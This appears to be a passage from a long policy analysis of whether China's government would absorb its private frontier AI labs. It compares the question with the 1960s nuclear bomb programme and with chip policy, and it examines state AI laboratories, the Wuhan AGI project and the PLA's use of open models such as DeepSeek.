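By September 1964 the bomb was nearly ready. Zhou (1964), in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, asked Mao to choose between testing it that autumn, testing it the next spring together with a bomb dropped from an aircraft, and waiting until a second set of bases was ready. Mao chose the autumn, reasoning that since the bomb would scare people, China should test it early. Zhou ordered that only eight leaders should know the date. He also invented a code in which the bomb was "Miss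 Qiu", the tower was her "dressing table" and the detonator was her "braid", according to an extract from a book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel in ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*.

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. That interval of two years and eight months was the shortest among the first five nuclear powers (France took eight and a half years). China launched its first satellite in April 1970.

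### A merger inside the programme

The Central Special Committee left nearly all of the 900 organisations in place and told them what to do. In at least one case, though, the programme did something close to merging labs.

The Lanzhou plant separated uranium isotopes by forcing a gas through thin porous membranes. In 1960 the government told several institutes to develop a Chinese version of the Soviet membrane, among them a steel institute in Beijing, a mining college in Changsha and the Atomic Energy Institute. The institutes did not share results, so each started from nothing. An engineer who collected the steel institute's assignment remembered that it listed the required performance in numbers without units, and he suspected that the official who gave it to him didn't understand the numbers either.

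In late 1961 the ministries brought the teams together at the steel institute. The Changsha college sent more than twenty people after the nuclear minister wrote personally to its head. The group grew from a few dozen researchers to more than 200, and in 1964 it made a trial batch of 8,000 membranes. Cao, Jin and Qian attribute much of this success to pooling the teams. It is probably the best evidence from the 1960s for merging labs, because the separate teams had been repeating one another's work.

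But most of the Changsha staff went back to their employers when the job was done, so even here the state lent people to a project and left their employers intact. The researchers also knew what they had to make, because they had scraps of used Soviet membranes to take apart. The new membranes did not pass their tests in the plant's machines until 1965, so the uranium in the first bomb had almost certainly gone through Soviet ones.

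### What it cost

The programme cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* That is roughly a third of all Chinese government spending in 1957. The country was very poor, and a famine killed tens of millions of people from 1959 to 1961. Many of the programme's staff were starving.

Politics did further damage. In the anti-rightist campaign that began in 1957, the party labelled 30% of Peking University's physics graduates "rightists" and sent them to the countryside, where they could not help design a bomb. During the Cultural Revolution, Maoist radicals persecuted or killed important members of the programme. Secrecy was another hazard. When one of the first leaders of the membrane work at the steel institute mislaid a draft drawing, the whole laboratory searched for it with sticks. They did not find it, and his superiors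 demoted him and moved him elsewhere.

The focus on weapons also held back civilian work. Chen finds that work on nuclear power, medicine and farming stopped or shrank as soon as the state began to push for the bomb in earnest. China did not connect a nuclear power station to its grid until 1991.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes much of the programme's success to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran it and let scientists decide scientific questions. In 1961 he obtained the leadership's approval for fourteen rules on research institutes, one of which limited political study to an average of one working day a week, which was little by the standards of the time. The programme seems to have done best where the party supplied people and money and otherwise did not interfere, so it is a poor precedent for taking over the AI labs to control them more closely.

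### The new-type whole-nation system

The party calls this kind of mobilisation the "whole-nation system" (举国体制), a term it also uses for the selection of Olympic athletes. The "new-type" version dates to about 2011, when science ministry officials held a seminar in Shanghai on running sixteen state megaprojects in a market economy. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase from that seminar to a decision of the party's Central Committee in October 2019. In September 2022 Xi presided over the adoption of a resolution on it. The party released only excerpts, which define the system as a way of tackling "key core technologies" and bottlenecks. The state sets the goals, though the definition keeps the party's usual wording about the market's "decisive role".

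In March 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct the system. Naughton and colleagues consider it the fourth body of its kind. The earlier ones followed the split with Moscow, the Western sanctions of 1989 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and this one came five months after Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. Chinese leaders evidently create such bodies when foreigners cut them off or threaten them. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) reports that the commission is headed by Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who was Xi's chief of staff for ten years. The science ministry acts as its secretariat, and the party has not published a list of its members.

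The commission sets national research tasks and decides which get the most resources. For each task, officials normally choose a target, usually a finished product, and make one organisation responsible for delivering it. That organisation assembles a consortium of institutes, universities and companies and divides up the work by contract. Sometimes officials publish a technical problem and let anyone bid to solve it. The lead organisation is most often a state company or a research institute. For example, a state electronics group leads 21 participants in a consortium for gallium nitride devices, which are used in 5G base stations and military electronics. Only two of the eleven companies among the participants are private.

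Cheung counts two dozen consortia at the central level, led by central state companies and with private firms among the core members. This arrangement is the best argument from doctrine for expecting a takeover. If officials set up an AGI consortium in the usual way, a company like China Mobile would lead it and DeepSeek would be a subcontractor. But DeepSeek would keep its owners as a subcontractor, and a lead company that had never trained a frontier model would have great difficulty supervising a frontier lab.

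Since 2022 the government has also wanted companies, including leading private technology firms, to head some consortia. Officials can therefore put a private lab in charge of a national task without departing from the doctrine.

The new system has far more priorities than Zhou's committee had. Naughton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there were as many as fifty national projects and hundreds of provincial consortia. Zhejiang alone planned fifty. Some local governments asked residents to suggest technologies that might count as bottlenecks. With so many priorities, a lab gains little from being on the list. The commission would have to rank AGI above most other priorities to give it support like the bomb received.

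Some writers in China want the whole-nation system applied narrowly. Li Zhe, a researcher at an academy under the science ministry, argues that it generally doesn't suit innovation for market competition or open-ended basic research. Frontier labs spend most of their time on these two kinds of work. His view doesn't bind the Politburo, which could declare AGI a key core technology at any time, but it shows that even some supporters of the system would find it a poor fit for AI labs.

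### Chips, where Beijing has tried hardest

Semiconductors are the best modern example of the doctrine at work. MERICS puts the three phases of the Big Fund at 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion yuan (2019) and 340 billion yuan (2024). The total of 683 billion yuan is more than eleven times the size of the national AI fund, and provinces and cities have added their own money.

Huawei, a private company that describes itself as owned by its employees, came to coordinate the effort. After the United States blacklisted it in 2019, it lost access to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and had to find or create Chinese suppliers for almost everything. By 2025 it was the de facto leader of China's chip "national team", with access to as much as 70% of the capacity of SMIC, the partly state-owned company that makes its chips. Huawei's investment arm funds firms throughout the supply chain, often alongside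 a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* lists Huawei among the party's "national strategic" forces, with state companies and national laboratories, but ordinary private firms only as "social resources".

This effort has produced results. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, which no other Chinese company could do as of 2025, and YMTC, another Big Fund success, became the country's top maker of memory chips. Huawei's 910B processor roughly matched Nvidia's A100 on paper, but the A100 was already an old chip and Huawei's software crashed often. Twelve years after the Big Fund began, Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does.

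A good deal of the money disappeared. The chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-controlled group and one of the Big Fund's best-known beneficiaries, went to prison for embezzlement. HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan, announced a 128 billion yuan factory, ran out of cash in 2020 and dismissed its staff the next year without having sold a chip. In 2022 party investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president and several managers of the firm that invested its money. The industry minister lost his post in a corruption inquiry the same year, and Cheung notes that his successor lost it at the end of 2024, reportedly also on suspicion of corruption.

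The failures show that officials with a lot of money and an urgent goal find it hard to tell a good project from a fraud. Huawei was easier to judge because, like the AI labs, it had customers and a record of making products that worked. The failures don't prove that private ownership works better, since they involved both state-controlled and private companies.

Chips are also the industry where Beijing had the strongest reasons to take over a private champion, but it did not take over Huawei. Huawei may be a special case, because it has worked closely with the state for decades and American sanctions left it little choice but to build what Beijing wanted. A lab with foreign investors and customers might be less cooperative. Still, Huawei's position at SMIC is an example of giving one private company first claim on scarce supplies instead of merging it with its rivals. Other Chinese chip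 designers have had to compete for the SMIC capacity that Huawei doesn't use. A similar arrangement in AI could ruin the labs that weren't chosen, even if the state bought none of them.

MERICS finds that the state supports chips most heavily and gives AI models much less direct help. This makes sense if the aim is to escape foreign control, because China's labs were catching up by themselves and nobody could cut them off from published research as easily as Washington cut off Huawei.

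### AI since April 2025

Xi called for using the whole-nation system in AI at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, he asked China to "make full use of the advantages" of the new-type system (充分发挥新型举国体制优势), rely on itself and emphasise applications (突出应用导向). In a passage the Jamestown Foundation quotes in Chinese, he also called for an innovation system "led by enterprises" (企业主导) that brings together industry, universities and research institutes.

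The word for "enterprises" includes state companies, so the private labs can't treat this as a promise that they will be in charge. But the enterprises that lead in AI models are private, and Xi had met DeepSeek's founder only two months earlier. It would have been odd for him to say "enterprises" if he wanted state institutes to take the lead.

On 3 June 2025 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, held a meeting to carry out Xi's instructions. According to Johnson, the ministry planned to expand computing power, build industrial data sets, write technical standards, improve tax incentives and support specialised AI companies. He interprets the meeting as the start of a mobilisation and says AI has become a national project, but these measures are much milder than that suggests. None of them transfers researchers or factories, as the 1961 decree did, or makes one organisation responsible for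 building AGI by a certain date.

Johnson also notes that official sources have credited the same system with China's progress in Covid vaccines, chips and lunar exploration. Sinovac, a private company, developed one of the country's two most widely used Covid vaccines with a lot of state help, and stayed private.

The commission may have assigned AI work in secret. The science minister, Yin Hejun, said in July 2024 that its work had helped speed up several strategic fields, including AI, and that it had approved several major national projects. Cheung could find a public announcement of only one, on mineral resources deep underground. Details of consortia are usually secret, so a research contract with DeepSeek could easily go unnoticed.

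### How far the analogy holds

| | Bomb programme | Advanced chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A weapon that other countries already had | Chips that foreign companies already make | AGI, which has no agreed design |
| Customer | The armed forces | Phone makers, data centres and the state | Consumers, companies and developers, many of them abroad |
| Leaders at the outset | State institutes | Private and part state-owned companies | Mostly private labs |
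| Foreign supplies | Soviet equipment and advice, until 1960 | Foreign tools, software and memory, now restricted | Nvidia chips, now restricted |
| Openness | Extreme secrecy | Trade and state secrets | Many published models and methods |

Chip development resembles the bomb programme much more than AI development does. Zhou's committee could divide the work among 900 organisations because physicists already knew that a bomb was possible and roughly which parts it needed. Huawei's engineers can likewise measure their chips against Nvidia's, but nobody yet knows which parts AGI would need.

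The bomb programme also had a single customer, which wanted a small number of working weapons and cared little about the price. Cheung notes that China's output of strategic weapons stayed low throughout the Mao years, and the planners could accept that. Beijing wants AI in most of China's factories, offices and phones, so a project that produced one highly capable but expensive model would meet only part of its aims.

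The biggest difference is ownership. By the end of 1956 the state had taken over nearly all of China's private industry, and the physicists worked for the government. When the party ordered 86 senior scientists and engineers to change jobs, it had no shareholders to compensate or share options to cancel. The programme is therefore a guide to how Beijing might run a national AGI project, but it offers almost no help with the earlier step of taking companies from their founders.

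Dependence on foreign hardware is the closest match between the nuclear programme and AI today, though it supports a national effort on chips more than a merger of labs. The Lanzhou plant could keep enriching uranium with the equipment the Soviets had left behind, but an AI lab that stopped receiving new chips would fall behind within a year or two, whoever owned it.

The membrane teams needed to merge partly because secrecy kept them from talking to one another. DeepSeek and Moonshot learn from each other's published work, so they already have much of what the institutes gained by moving into one building. If Beijing made the labs keep their methods secret, they would start to duplicate work as the institutes did in 1960, and the case for putting them in one place would be much stronger.

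The doctrine can work through private firms, as it already does in the chip industry. But it usually puts a state company or institute in charge, which could still lead to absorption because staff and chips tend to go to the organisation in charge. If the commission ever makes AGI a national task, much will depend on which organisation it chooses to lead the work. Choosing DeepSeek or Alibaba would repeat the Huawei arrangement, while choosing a central state company would put the private labs under a manager with good reasons to want their staff for itself.

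## State-run laboratories as a possible home for a national project

The state already funds several large AI laboratories. If one of them could build AGI, Beijing would have little reason to take over DeepSeek or Moonshot, but for now none looks likely to succeed. The best state laboratories produce capable models, though several of their most important models in 2026 started from a model that a private lab had trained. A national project in a state laboratory would therefore need the private labs' engineers, or at least a steady supply of their models.

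### The candidates

| Laboratory | Backers and year founded | Main research | Notable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government, 2020 | Large models, AI for science, model testing | Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview (2026) |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing city and the science ministry, 2018 | Image and video models, robots | Emu3.5 (2025) |
| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) | Beijing city and two ministries, 2020 | Agents that learn by acting in an environment | Tong Tong, a simulated child (2024) |
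| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen and Guangdong province, 2018 | Computing networks, training on Huawei chips | Peng Cheng Mind (2023) |
| Zhejiang Lab | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, 2017 | Computing for science | GeoGPT, for earth scientists |
| Institute of Automation (CASIA) | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 1956 | Models that combine text, images and video | Zidong Taichu 5.0 (2026) |

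The laboratories' budgets and staff numbers are hard to compare because their money comes from cities, ministries, research grants and partners, and many of their researchers also work at universities. Most of the laboratories have strong ties to one city or province. Choosing a home for a national project would therefore mean choosing between Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and the cities not chosen would have their own local champions to protect.

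Some state-run laboratories have disclosed their computing power, which is small by the standards of frontier labs. Peng Cheng's main machine, Cloud Brain II, has 4,096 Huawei chips with a combined peak of about 1,000 petaflops, roughly equal to that of 1,000 Nvidia H100s. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The laboratory has planned a successor sixteen times as large. CASIA's main partner in Wuhan, a city computing centre, had 400 petaflops in September 2024. DeepSeek's reported allocation of Huawei chips alone is about ten times as powerful as Cloud Brain II.

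Beijing could fix this weakness fairly quickly by giving a state laboratory more chips, but building a team that knows how to use them would take longer.

### Building on private models

In September 2026 the national supercomputing network, which lets researchers use state computing centres remotely, added six new models or model families within a month. *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (赵, 2026) describes their origins. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Atria Dawn Preview, an agent for research and engineering, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Zidong Taichu 5.0 uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for language and a vision component from Nvidia. Nex-AGI, a project started by the Shanghai Innovation Institute, built its largest model on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. China Telecom, a central state-owned company, released its own model, but its architecture borrows heavily from designs DeepSeek had published.

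In February, Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with a trillion parameters, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) presented as the largest open model of its kind. Later in the year, the laboratory further trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on hundreds of scientific tasks. According to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the laboratory's own description, the smaller model performed about as well as the trillion-parameter one on several core scientific tasks. A result like that gives a public laboratory good reason to start from Alibaba's work rather than repeat it.

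Borrowing is normal in AI, and the private labs have learned a great deal from American models. The state laboratories have also trained large models from scratch. BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters in 2021, more than any other model announced by then, and Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its early InternLM models itself. But because of the borrowing, good scores for a state model in 2026 are weaker evidence that the laboratory could have produced it alone.

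### How the newest models compare

The best available comparison comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory itself. Its paper *Intern-S2-Preview* (August 2026) reports scores for a 397-billion-parameter model and leading private models. The scores below are percentages, except on the last two tests, which use their own 100-point scales.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | ResearchClawBench | Biology-Instructions |
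|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 67.4 | 61.6 | 18.4 | 56.9 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 77.9 | 62.1 | 23.4 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Moonshot) | 66.3 | 57.6 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 64.0 | 55.4 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84.6 | 69.2 | 21.7 | 6.8 |

Terminal-Bench consists of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The state model solved about one more than Moonshot's and nine fewer than Z.ai's. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, it nearly matched Z.ai's. ResearchClawBench tests whether an agent can redo the research behind a published paper from the raw data, and every model did badly.

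The enormous lead in biology is less impressive than it looks, because the laboratory trained its model for this kind of task and the others are general models. But it does show that the state laboratories have chosen to work on scientific tasks. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the same priority. In July it launched version 2.0 of a scientific model that, according to Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026), should combine general AI with specialised scientific skills.

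The 397-billion-parameter Intern model is the same size as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and may well have started from it, as the smaller version did. If so, the sixteen-point difference between them on Terminal-Bench is a fair measure of what the laboratory added. An improvement that large suggests the laboratory is good at the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

The comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, and this makes the state laboratory look stronger than it otherwise would. Z.ai was also moving quickly, releasing GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In Z.ai's own tests, which SemiAnalysis collected, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 81.0 for GLM-5.2, and 28.3 on the harder version 3.0, up from 4.6. Z.ai's test set-up may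 differ from Shanghai's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gain of seven points on version 2.1 in two months is a lot for a state laboratory to keep up with. Atria, which came out a few weeks after GLM-5.3, still used GLM-5.2.

A state laboratory that is a few months behind could be good enough for most government purposes, but it would not satisfy a leadership that thought AGI was close and would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage.

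### The Wuhan project

Some state researchers hope to reach AGI by a different route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two groups in the same high-tech zone in Wuhan, an industrial city about 700 miles from Beijing.

CASIA, Huawei and the zone's authorities began the first project in May 2021, aiming to spread AI through the city's industry and build "autonomously controllable AGI". An institute with a planned staff of 200 followed in December. The group's main product is Zidong Taichu, and by September 2024 the computing centre that runs it was serving about 300 companies.

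Peking University set up the second group in November 2022. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for China in 2020 and also founded BIGAI. Zhu doesn't believe a model can become generally intelligent by training on a fixed collection of text. In his "embodied" approach, developers give an AI values and put it in a real or simulated environment. The values give it reasons to explore, and it learns from the results of its actions, so it should need far less data. Hannas and colleagues expect the developers' chosen values to serve the party's priorities.

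By October 2024 Zhu's group had built version 1.0 of what it calls a large-scale social simulator, which combines data about individuals, groups and public services in a three-dimensional model of a city where simulated people interact. Officials could use it to test policies or get early warning of trouble, and Zhu mentioned monitoring the movement of crowds. In March 2025 a BIGAI scientist described a virtual society of millions of people. The developers hope that helping to run the city will make the AI more intelligent, and therefore better at running it.

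Hannas and colleagues consider the project potentially far more important than DeepSeek's early work. The evidence for this is thin and comes mostly from the developers' own announcements, which describe a city simulator for local government planning and surveillance. They don't show the system acquiring skills that nobody built into it, and it could be very useful to officials without bringing AGI any closer.

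The Wuhan project also depends more on language models than its reputation as an alternative suggests. Zidong Taichu was a large model from the start, and its latest version gets its language ability from Alibaba. Hannas and colleagues also cite a related simulator, published by sixteen Tsinghua University researchers in February 2025, that uses language models to simulate people. Only Zhu's theory is clearly a separate route, and it remains unproven.

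But a city government can give researchers access to traffic systems, hospitals and factories on a scale that no start-up could arrange. The central government is interested too, since the national science foundation invited work on such simulations in its 2025 guide for AGI projects.

Private companies are also working on embodied AI. In October 2026 Daxiao Robotics, a Shanghai company whose chairman co-founded the AI firm SenseTime, released a nine-billion-parameter model that helps robots locate objects. The promotional article *六项评测超越GPT6 Astra，大晓机器人发布具身新模型* (王, 2026) reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on six of eight tests of this ability and also did well against BAAI's models.

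Taking over DeepSeek would do Beijing little good if Zhu is right about how to reach AGI. If he is wrong, Beijing will still have to rely on the private labs, even with the Wuhan project. The project is a sensible and fairly cheap hedge for a government that doesn't know which approach will work.

### Rival, host or evaluator

A state laboratory could compete directly with the private labs, which would give Beijing a frontier lab under its own command without having to seize one. If it didn't use the private labs' models, it would need enough chips for a full research programme. For a model like Kimi K3, that could mean up to a third of Huawei's best training chips for 2026. This would leave the private labs with fewer chips, but they would keep their owners and staff.

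Shanghai AI Laboratory has some ambition for this role. Its paper on Atria, listed on the laboratory's *Intern Large Models* page, has a bold title, *The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence*, although Atria is built on a competitor's model.

A state laboratory could instead be a neutral host, running a large cluster and allotting time on it. The private labs would send engineers to work on shared problems, such as making training reliable on Huawei chips. The engineers would return to their labs afterwards, much as most of the bomb programme's membrane researchers returned to their institutions. This could bring some of the benefits of pooling compute while keeping the labs as competitors.

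The private labs would have to trust the host, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is an awkward choice because it builds competing models. Peng Cheng would be more suitable because it has concentrated on computing infrastructure, knows Huawei's hardware well, and doesn't have a leading model to promote. The United States put BAAI on an export blacklist in March 2025, so private labs that still buy American technology might not want to work too closely with it.

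The third possibility is to give a state laboratory the right to test private companies' models before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs OpenCompass, a platform for comparing models. But OpenCompass can only test what developers make available, and officials know least about the models that labs keep in-house. Testing those would require a legal duty for labs to hand them over or let testers use them on the lab's premises.

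An evaluator would need far fewer chips than a rival developer and would give Beijing much of the information it lacks. A lab would have good reason to worry if the people examining its unreleased model were also building a competing one, so the evaluator should be a separate institution or at least a separate team. Even then, a lab could hide its best work from the evaluator, just as it could from an owner.

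None of these roles requires Beijing to absorb the frontier AI labs. Hosting comes closest to absorption, because a temporary transfer of engineers could become permanent if the host also controlled the chips.

### Why people leave

State laboratories struggle to keep the people a national project would need most. Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua, is the obvious example. Tang Jie, a leading member of the research group behind the company, also led BAAI's work on Wu Dao. Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before founding Moonshot. Public money therefore helped train some of the people who later overtook the public laboratories.

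Pay is part of the reason. Ordinary public institutes have limits on their total wage bill. Cities set up several of the newer laboratories as "new-type research institutions" partly to avoid such limits. These laboratories can offer good salaries, but not shares in a company that may soon be worth tens of billions of dollars.

Purchasing is slower as well. Under China's procurement law, a public tender must stay open for at least twenty days, and preparing one takes longer. Since 2016 the finance ministry has let central research institutes buy scientific equipment more freely, but a laboratory spending public money still has to justify its choice of supplier. Tenders are also public, and in 2024 Reuters used them to identify Chinese state institutes that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Such exposure could make it harder for a laboratory to buy more.

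Researchers at public institutes also advance their careers mainly through papers, grants and titles. This rewards new ideas more than the months of cleaning data and fixing failed training runs that a frontier model requires. Intern-S2-Preview contains many new ideas, including a separate module for forecasting numerical data and an attachable memory for biology. These may be valuable for science, but a company short of chips would probably have worked on the model's coding ability instead.

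These problems don't affect every laboratory equally, and some people move in the other direction. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, went on to run Zhejiang Lab, and Zhu gave up a professorship in California. Beijing could also exempt a national project from the rules on pay and purchasing, as it has often done for favoured programmes. It would find it much harder to change what researchers regard as a successful career.

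If Beijing absorbed DeepSeek, moving its engineers into a public institute would subject them to the rules that drove earlier researchers out. Buying a majority stake in the company and leaving its managers, salaries and purchasing alone would be less disruptive. So even a government determined to own the frontier AI companies would have good reason to keep them out of its existing state-run laboratories.

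## How the military can reach private AI without a takeover

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) already uses models from private labs, and apparently gets most of them without dealing with the labs. It can download the models itself or hire other companies to build them into its systems. Military need would therefore give Beijing a reason to absorb a lab mainly if the PLA wanted a model the lab hadn't published, or the lab's own engineers.

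### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion connects the PLA with private technology companies by making civilian technology available to the armed forces and military technology available for civilian use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007. Xi has tried to bring the two sectors much closer together, and in 2017 the party created a central commission for this purpose, headed by him. Officials now use the term less in public, but their aims seem unchanged.

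For most companies, military-civil fusion means selling to the PLA. The PLA publishes notices of what it wants, companies and universities bid, and the PLA announces the winner. Suppliers have to register, and classified work requires a further clearance. Even a small public contract can be worth having, because it may lead to invitation-only contracts with better margins than civilian sales. Registered suppliers can also get subsidies.

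Universities provide another channel. The industry ministry oversees seven with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong has research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua, where Z.ai began, has agreements with two state missile and space groups. Such partnerships can include joint laboratories, where civilian and military researchers work on the same project.

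The policy can extend to complete weapons, which the PLA had historically bought only from state companies. One of the first known exceptions was the TB-001, a combat drone that the drone maker Sichuan Tengden sold to the PLA Rocket Force. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it before the sale.

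Military-civil fusion mostly depends on companies wanting the work, but Chinese law also allows the state to demand their help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the National Defence Law gives them a general duty to support defence. Neither law specifies whether a lab must hand over an unpublished model or lend its engineers to the PLA, and no publicly known case has settled the question. The courts would be very unlikely to side with a founder who refused the armed forces.

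### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the notices, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included drones, virtual reality and data processing. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, the researchers examined the 338 that won two or more.

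| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The number of contracts for state companies is estimated from the study's averages. Nontraditional vendors are firms that don't describe themselves as state-owned, although many probably have less obvious ties to the state.

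These vendors made up 72% of the organisations but won a little under half of the group's contracts and only 26% of the disclosed money, while state companies won 63%. The 72% figure is the study's best-known result, but it makes the PLA look more dependent on private firms than the other figures do. The study also leaves out classified contracts, so it provides the least evidence about the most sensitive work.

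None of the vendors the study profiles is a frontier lab. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. The speech-recognition company iFlytek sold it in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners afterwards. Other leading vendors sell satellite-image software or drones. Only five of the 338 organisations are headquartered in Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

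The sums are also small. About three-quarters of the notices gave a price, and those contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years. DeepSeek raised about thirty times as much in its October 2026 round alone. Unless the classified contracts are far larger, a frontier lab has little financial reason to seek military work.

The PLA can also reach private models through state laboratories. The Institute of Automation, which makes Zidong Taichu, won five of the contracts, including one to develop audio-processing algorithms. The institute's newest model gets its language ability from Alibaba's Qwen, so a future contract could bring Alibaba's work into a military system without Alibaba's involvement.

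### Downloading a model or hiring an integrator

The simplest way for the PLA to get a frontier model is to download one. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have published strong open-weight models. The lab doesn't have to agree and may never find out. DeepSeek's earlier licence forbade military use, but the company released R1 in January 2025 under a standard open-source licence without that restriction.

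Sometimes the military needs to do very little to use private AI. McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gives an example. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. American export controls cover the H100, so the chips were probably harder to get than the models.

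A unit without its own AI specialists can hire an integrator, a company that builds an existing model into a larger system. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of these contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private hardware company that has clearance for classified projects and uses mainly Huawei chips.

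Reuters (2025) independently reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, but couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had found. Both counts are tiny, given that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. But units can download a free model without publishing a tender, so actual use could be much greater.

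The requests cover a wide range of tasks. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui asked for a cybersecurity training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models and perform "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and psychological attack systems.

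A tender is only evidence of what a unit wanted. Some products do exist. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't confirm this claim, and the figures don't show whether the assessments were any good.

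Some PLA researchers have doubts too. Jamestown cites experts at an army academy who found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. V3 was more suitable, but reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other analysts worry that opponents could study an open model to learn how to manipulate it. This is the biggest weakness of downloaded models for the PLA, because the American armed forces can download the same ones.

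An integrator can add military data and a better interface, but probably can't correct deep faults in a model it didn't train. Integrators also vary in quality. The PLA reportedly suspended 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. If the PLA has trouble finding reliable integrators, it would have reason to go to the labs directly.

### Going to the lab itself

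The PLA could hire a lab to adapt the lab's own model. The lab's engineers know how they trained it, so they could retrain it on military data, make it refuse fewer requests and fix it when it failed. The PLA would be a customer, and the lab would keep its current owners.

But if the lab sells to the military, it could lose chips and foreign revenue to American sanctions, while the average contract for a nontraditional vendor is worth only $170,000. Its engineers would also need clearance to see secret data, and some might not want it.

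The PLA could instead demand a model that the lab has not released. This would be state command over a release, the fourth of the five steps of control, but it would not change the lab's ownership. The demand could fail if the PLA didn't know the model existed. Even if the lab handed it over, the PLA would need enough chips to run it and people who understood it. A model goes out of date within months, so the PLA would have to keep demanding new ones.

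The PLA could get a much more useful model by paying the lab for regular updates than by seizing a single copy. That requires a long relationship with the lab's engineers but not state ownership.

### What Washington alleges

American officials say some Chinese labs already help the military directly. In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions about military use. The spokesperson gave no evidence showing whether DeepSeek's staff worked for the PLA or the PLA merely used DeepSeek's models.

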